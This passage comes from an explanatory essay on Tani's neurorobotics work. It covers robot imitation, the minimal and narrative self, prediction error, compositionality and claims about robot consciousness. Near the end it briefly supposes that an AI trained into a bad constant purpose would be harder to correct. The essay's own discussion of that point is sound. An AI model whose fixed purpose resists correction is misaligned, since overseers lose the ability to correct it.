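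Synchronised imitation also leaves out much of what infants do. A baby can reply to a voice with a smile instead of copying it, but for these robots any departure from copying counts as an error. The infants Trevarthen studied sometimes stopped responding to their mothers for a while and explored their own bodies, an option that Chame and colleagues say they did not give their robot. Infants may also use imitation to learn who someone is. In *Robots Learn to Recognize Individuals from Imitative Encounters with People and Avatars*, robots with a different architecture came to recognise people with whom they had exchanged imitations. Tani's robots cannot learn to recognise a partner in this way because their connection weights stay fixed during an interaction.

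The claim is more plausible for the human in a human-robot pair. Chame and colleagues want to study what it is like to engage with a robot directly, and a person holding a robot's hands could well feel that it is responding to her. Researchers could find out whether people do feel this, and whether the feeling depends on w, by asking them.

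## What do the robots show about the minimal and the narrative self?

A robot could keep its intention or give way to a partner without having any kind of self. Tani and White (2020), in *Cognitive neurorobotics and self in the shared world*, nevertheless use such robots to explain how people become aware of the minimal self and how a narrative self might develop. They call this part of their review speculation, and much of it is analogy. Most of the experiments they rely on are older than the PV-RNN.

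### A self noticed when prediction fails

Tani and White's main example is a small humanoid that Ito and colleagues trained in 2006 to either push a ball from side to side or grasp, lift and drop it. A single network produced both behaviors, and a few extra numbers, called parametric biases, determined which one the robot performed. Tani and White treat these numbers as the robot's intention. After training, error regression kept adjusting them to reduce the error in predicting the ball's position and the robot's joint angles.

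In one run, the robot was pushing the ball from side to side when it bounced too hard off one hand and rolled to the middle. This caused a large prediction error. The program adjusted the parametric biases until the error fell. The new values were those for lifting and dropping the ball, so the robot started to lift it without being told to switch.

Before the bounce, the robot's predictions were accurate and it moved automatically. Tani and White say that the minimal self is present then, but only implicitly, because nothing separates the agent from the object it is handling. The bounce ends this unity, and the robot has to find an intention that fits what happened. Tani and White propose that this effort comes with an awareness of the gap between the agent's routine and its situation, and that the minimal self becomes an object of consciousness only then.

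The idea dates from Tani's time at Sony. In *An Interpretation of the “Self” From the Dynamical Systems Perspective* (1998), Tani described a wheeled robot that circled a small workspace and learned to predict the next of five landmarks. After every 15 landmarks, the program retrained the network on the landmarks the robot had met, mixed with sequences that the network recalled from earlier training. In steady phases, the predictions were good, and when the network ran on its own output, its activity repeated every five steps. In unsteady phases, the predictions failed, and the activity stopped repeating and was sometimes chaotic. Tani compared the robot to Martin Heidegger's carpenter, who notices himself and his hammer as separate things only when the hammering goes wrong.

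### Why prediction keeps failing

Tani programmed the 1998 robot to look at objects for longer when its predictions were poor, and it could not steer while looking. Poor predictions therefore made its path more winding, which could lead it to misidentify landmarks, and the network then learned from the faulty sequence.

Tani and White describe a similar loop in the ball-handling robot. A new intention changes the predicted joint angles, the arms move the ball, and the ball's new position causes a new error. The network has learned from a limited number of examples and has little time to find the best intention. Friction also makes the ball hard to predict. They conclude that prediction can never succeed permanently, and that the minimal self must therefore alternate between unconscious and conscious phases.

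"Never" may be too strong for a robot in an unchanging room. In two of Tani's three runs, the network's activity kept changing, but in the third, training removed the errors early. That robot's long unsteady phase began only after Tani added a corner to the workspace. The argument is stronger for the world outside the laboratory, where things change.

Froese and Taguchi argued in 2019 that an agent can make sense of its interactions with the world if physical causes leave some room for indeterminism. They trace this indeterminism to quantum effects amplified by the loop between agent and world. Tani and White think chaos is enough, without what they call "mystic propositions", because tiny differences in a chaotic system's starting state soon lead to very different outcomes.

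But a chaotic system still follows a fixed rule, so it leaves no gap in the chain of causes. Chaos can make the ball unpredictable for the robot, which is all that the alternation between phases requires. If Froese and Taguchi are right that meaning depends on a gap in the chain of causes, however, chaos is not enough for meaning. The ball experiment cannot settle this, because the robot would encounter the same bounce with or without such a gap.

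### Does correcting an error make anything aware?

The argument is weakest in its step from effort to awareness. The change in the parametric biases fully explains why the robot lifted the ball. The claim that the robot also felt a gap at that moment adds no predictions about its arms, the ball or the error, so no measurement in the experiment could distinguish Tani and White's account from a purely functional one.

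It is also unclear what "effort" means here. The program runs the same number of rounds of correction at every step, whether the last prediction was good or bad. A failure leads to a larger error and a larger revision, but not to more computation.

People correct some errors without noticing them. If a target shifts slightly while someone's eyes are moving towards it, her hand can go to the new position even though she saw no shift. Tani and White could reply that she has only adjusted a movement, while their robot had to change its intention. This narrower claim would be easier to test. If it is right, errors that force people to change their plans should make them more aware of themselves than equally large errors that do not.

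A person who fumbles a ball may notice the failure but think only about the ball, without noticing herself. The robot's error included the ball's position, and the program revised the intention in response, but no part of the network represented that intention as the robot's own.

Tani conceded in 1998 that such descriptions of the self might never be more than metaphors. In *From Biological to Synthetic Neurorobotics Approaches to Understanding the Structure*, White and Tani (2017) accept that a machine could reproduce the activity patterns of a conscious brain and still experience nothing. They therefore distinguish "simulated" consciousness, which imitates the outward signs, from "formal" consciousness, their term for systems whose builders look for the source of subjectivity in the unstable interplay of prediction and perception. Because this distinction depends partly on what the builders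 are trying to do, calling a system "formal" does not show that they have succeeded. The case for Tani's robots also rests on a similarity between patterns, those in a network's activity and those in philosophers' descriptions of experience.

### Splitting experience into reusable parts

A story consists of events, but a robot senses a continuous stream of joint angles and images. In *Autonomy of 'Self' at Criticality*, Tani (2009) argued that an agent can describe its own past only once this stream has been split into parts. Everyday slips suggest where people make these divisions. Someone making coffee may pick up the cup instead of the spoon, but such slips happen only between one part of the task and the next.

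Tani and White think that inconsistent teaching causes the splitting. If a tutor always teaches movements A, B and C in that order, the network can predict each movement from the one before, and it learns the whole sequence as one long movement. If the tutor teaches A-B-C, A-B-A and A-C-B, the network can still learn each movement, but it cannot reliably predict which comes next, so the errors occur mainly at the transitions. These three lessons contain five different transitions, which allow eight sequences of three movements, including five that the tutor never taught. Tani's group calls the ability to build new sequences from reusable parts compositionality.

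Nishimoto and Tani demonstrated this in 2009 with a Sony humanoid whose network had slow and fast layers, as the PV-RNN does. Tutors guided the robot's hands through several tasks. In one, it grasped an object, lifted it up and down, and put it back. In another, it grasped the object and rotated it. The slow layers again learned the order of the movements.

Inconsistent teaching is not enough by itself, though. When Yamashita and Tani gave every layer the same time constant, the network did not develop reusable parts. It is less clear whether inconsistency is necessary, because Tani and White cite no experiment comparing consistent with inconsistent teaching.

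The mobile robot Yamabico, which Tani described in 1996, used such parts to make plans. A built-in controller steered it between obstacles. Whenever a new opening appeared, the experimenter chose at random whether the robot should take it. After about 200 of these choices, the network learned to predict what the robot would sense at the next junction.

Tani then gave the robot a goal by specifying the sensor reading it should get at its destination. Many junctions gave similar readings, so the robot first made a few random turns to work out where it was. The network then searched for sequences of turns that it predicted would lead to the goal by a short route. The robot carried out three of these plans, and one of them followed a route it had never travelled while exploring.

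This is good evidence that a network can recombine parts of its experience. It is weaker evidence of how the network finds those parts, because the built-in controller had already divided the routes at the junctions.

### Is a new plan a story about oneself?

Gallagher's account of the narrative self draws on the philosopher Paul Ricoeur, who thought people tell both true and fictional stories to reconcile experiences that seem to contradict each other. Tani and White see a parallel in their robots. The robots received contradictory lessons, and they learned parts that they could use both to rehearse the past and to plan things they had never done.

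The two kinds of contradiction are different, however. Lifting an object on one occasion conflicts with rotating it on another only if the same movement must always come next. A woman who considers herself loyal but has betrayed a friend has a conflict about who she is, and Yamabico's plans contain no conflict of that kind. A satellite navigation system can also combine familiar roads into a route that nobody has driven, but few people would call the route part of the system's life story.

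Some other robots come closer to having a narrative self. In *Understanding the Sense of Self through Robotics*, Prescott, Vogeley and Wykowska (2024) describe robots that pick out important events from a memory of past episodes and can report on themselves. The researchers suggest that these abilities could be the beginning of a narrative self.

The "shared world" in Tani and White's title includes other people. Human tutors introduce the inconsistency, since they teach different sequences and never repeat a movement exactly. They also correct the robots' mistakes. Nishimoto and Tani's tutors could feel through the robot's hands what it was about to do, and guided it when it went wrong. Tani and White think this exchange helped the robots learn and would be difficult to simulate.

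On Gallagher's account, too, other people help to form the self, partly through what they say about a person. A parent who tells a child that she was brave at the dentist gives her a description of herself, which she can repeat or dispute. A tutor who moves a robot's hand changes how the robot moves but gives it no description of itself.

### Language, physical robots and mental illness

Tani and White accept that a narrative self needs language. They cite work in which Sugita and Tani trained a mobile robot to carry out verb-noun commands such as "push blue". The robot's network developed a shared structure for combining verbs with nouns and actions with objects. This work has continued, and OIST's *Annual Report FY2025 Tani Unit* (2026) lists a 2025 *Science Robotics* paper on how compositionality develops when robots learn language and action together. Still, following the command "push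 blue" is much simpler than saying "I pushed the blue one yesterday", which needs a word for the speaker and a way to refer to the past.

They also argue that physical robots provide better evidence than simulations, because networks tuned over thousands of simulated trials often fail in a real, noisy body. This argument supports the ball experiment more than the later studies of two interacting robots, which were simulated. Success in a physical robot suggests that a mechanism is robust, but people may still use a different one.

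Another way to test these networks is to model mental illness with them. If a network resembles the brain in the relevant ways, disturbing it should produce something like symptoms. Yamashita and Tani tried this in 2012 with a humanoid robot whose network had one layer for intentions and one for movement. According to Prescott and colleagues, a mild disturbance left uncorrected errors between the layers, which resembled the abnormal feelings or thoughts of schizophrenia, while a severe one made the robot's actions disorganised or repetitive. In 2018, Idei and colleagues simulated autistic behaviour by giving a robot's network an unusual estimate of how precise its senses were.

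The comparison is more convincing for severe disturbances, because observers can see disorganised behaviour in both patients and robots. Mild disturbances matter more for claims about the self, but the robot has only an error signal to compare with the strange feeling a patient can report.

### Strong agency and awareness of self

For simplicity, Tani and White leave out the models with an adjustable meta-prior (w). Their older network penalises large parametric biases, but this penalty pulls them towards zero whatever the robot is doing. Unlike the PV-RNN's complexity term, it does not protect the current intention.

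The review and the agency studies also seem to conflict. Ohata and Tani link a strong sense of agency to keeping an intention despite errors, whereas Tani and White link awareness of self to changing an intention because of errors. Distinguishing the implicit self from the reflective self resolves part of the conflict, because an agent may have a strong sense of agency without noticing it. The table applies both accounts to a robot that uses the PV-RNN.

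| Partner's movement | w | Inside the network | Sense of agency (Ohata and Tani) | Minimal self (Tani and White) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As predicted | High | Little error or revision | Strong | Implicit |
| As predicted | Low | Little error or revision | Weak | Implicit |
| Not as predicted | Low | Large revision, little error left | Weak | Conscious during the revision |
| Not as predicted | High | Little revision, large error left | Strong | Unclear |

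The two accounts are compatible, except perhaps when a robot with a high w meets a partner who does not act as it predicted. The self should then no longer be implicit, because the prediction has failed, but the robot makes hardly any of the revision that is supposed to bring awareness.

People in this position are often very aware of themselves. A woman who holds a door shut while someone pushes from the other side knows that she is the one resisting, even though she has not changed her intention. Tani and White could account for this case by linking awareness to the remaining error instead of the revision. But then a network with such a high w that it ignored its sensory input would count as highly aware of itself.

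### Purpose and the question of consciousness

Neither account explains why an agent should keep one intention rather than another. In *On a Possible Basis for Metaphysical Self Development*, White (2022) identifies a person's purpose as the self that stays constant as circumstances change. Building on the 2020 review, White proposes that people form an image of an ideal future situation during adolescence and spend their lives trying to bring it about, as if following a calling. In dynamical systems terms, this purpose is a global attractor, a state to which the system tends to return from many different starting points.

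White suggests that a similar process could happen in AI systems, and discusses what this would mean for robot rights and value alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue aims that agree with human values. A constant purpose would help with alignment only if it was a good one. If training produced a bad purpose, its constancy would make it harder to correct.

Prescott and colleagues leave open whether robots could have subjective experience. They think robotics is well on the way to meeting one proposed minimum for selfhood, which requires an agent to identify with its whole body, locate itself in space and time, and have a point of view. They write that Gallagher treated one of Tani's robots as a possible instance of minimal phenomenal selfhood, although he doubted how much feedback alone could explain. But they also report the objection that living things actively maintain themselves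 and resist decay, which current robots barely do. The objection applies to Tani's robots because they lose nothing when a prediction fails.

Tani later made a stronger statement about consciousness in a July 2024 keynote lecture to the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness in Tokyo. Minoru Asada's conference report, *国際会議報告 ASSC27* (2024), reproduces some of his slides. On one, Tani labels predictable phases "unconscious" and unpredictable phases "conscious". On another, he cites the 2020 review and states that the effort to minimise free energy through repeated search "brings consciousness".

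Tani does not say in these slides whether the robots are conscious. Taken literally, the second slide would make them conscious all the time, because the program repeats its search at every step, even when prediction succeeds. If only failed predictions count, the robots would be conscious now and then, and experimenters would often cause those moments on purpose. Prescott and colleagues mention the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's warning that robots with subjective experience might suffer. Anyone who thinks Tani's statement applies to robots has reason to ask whether a failed prediction could feel bad to them.
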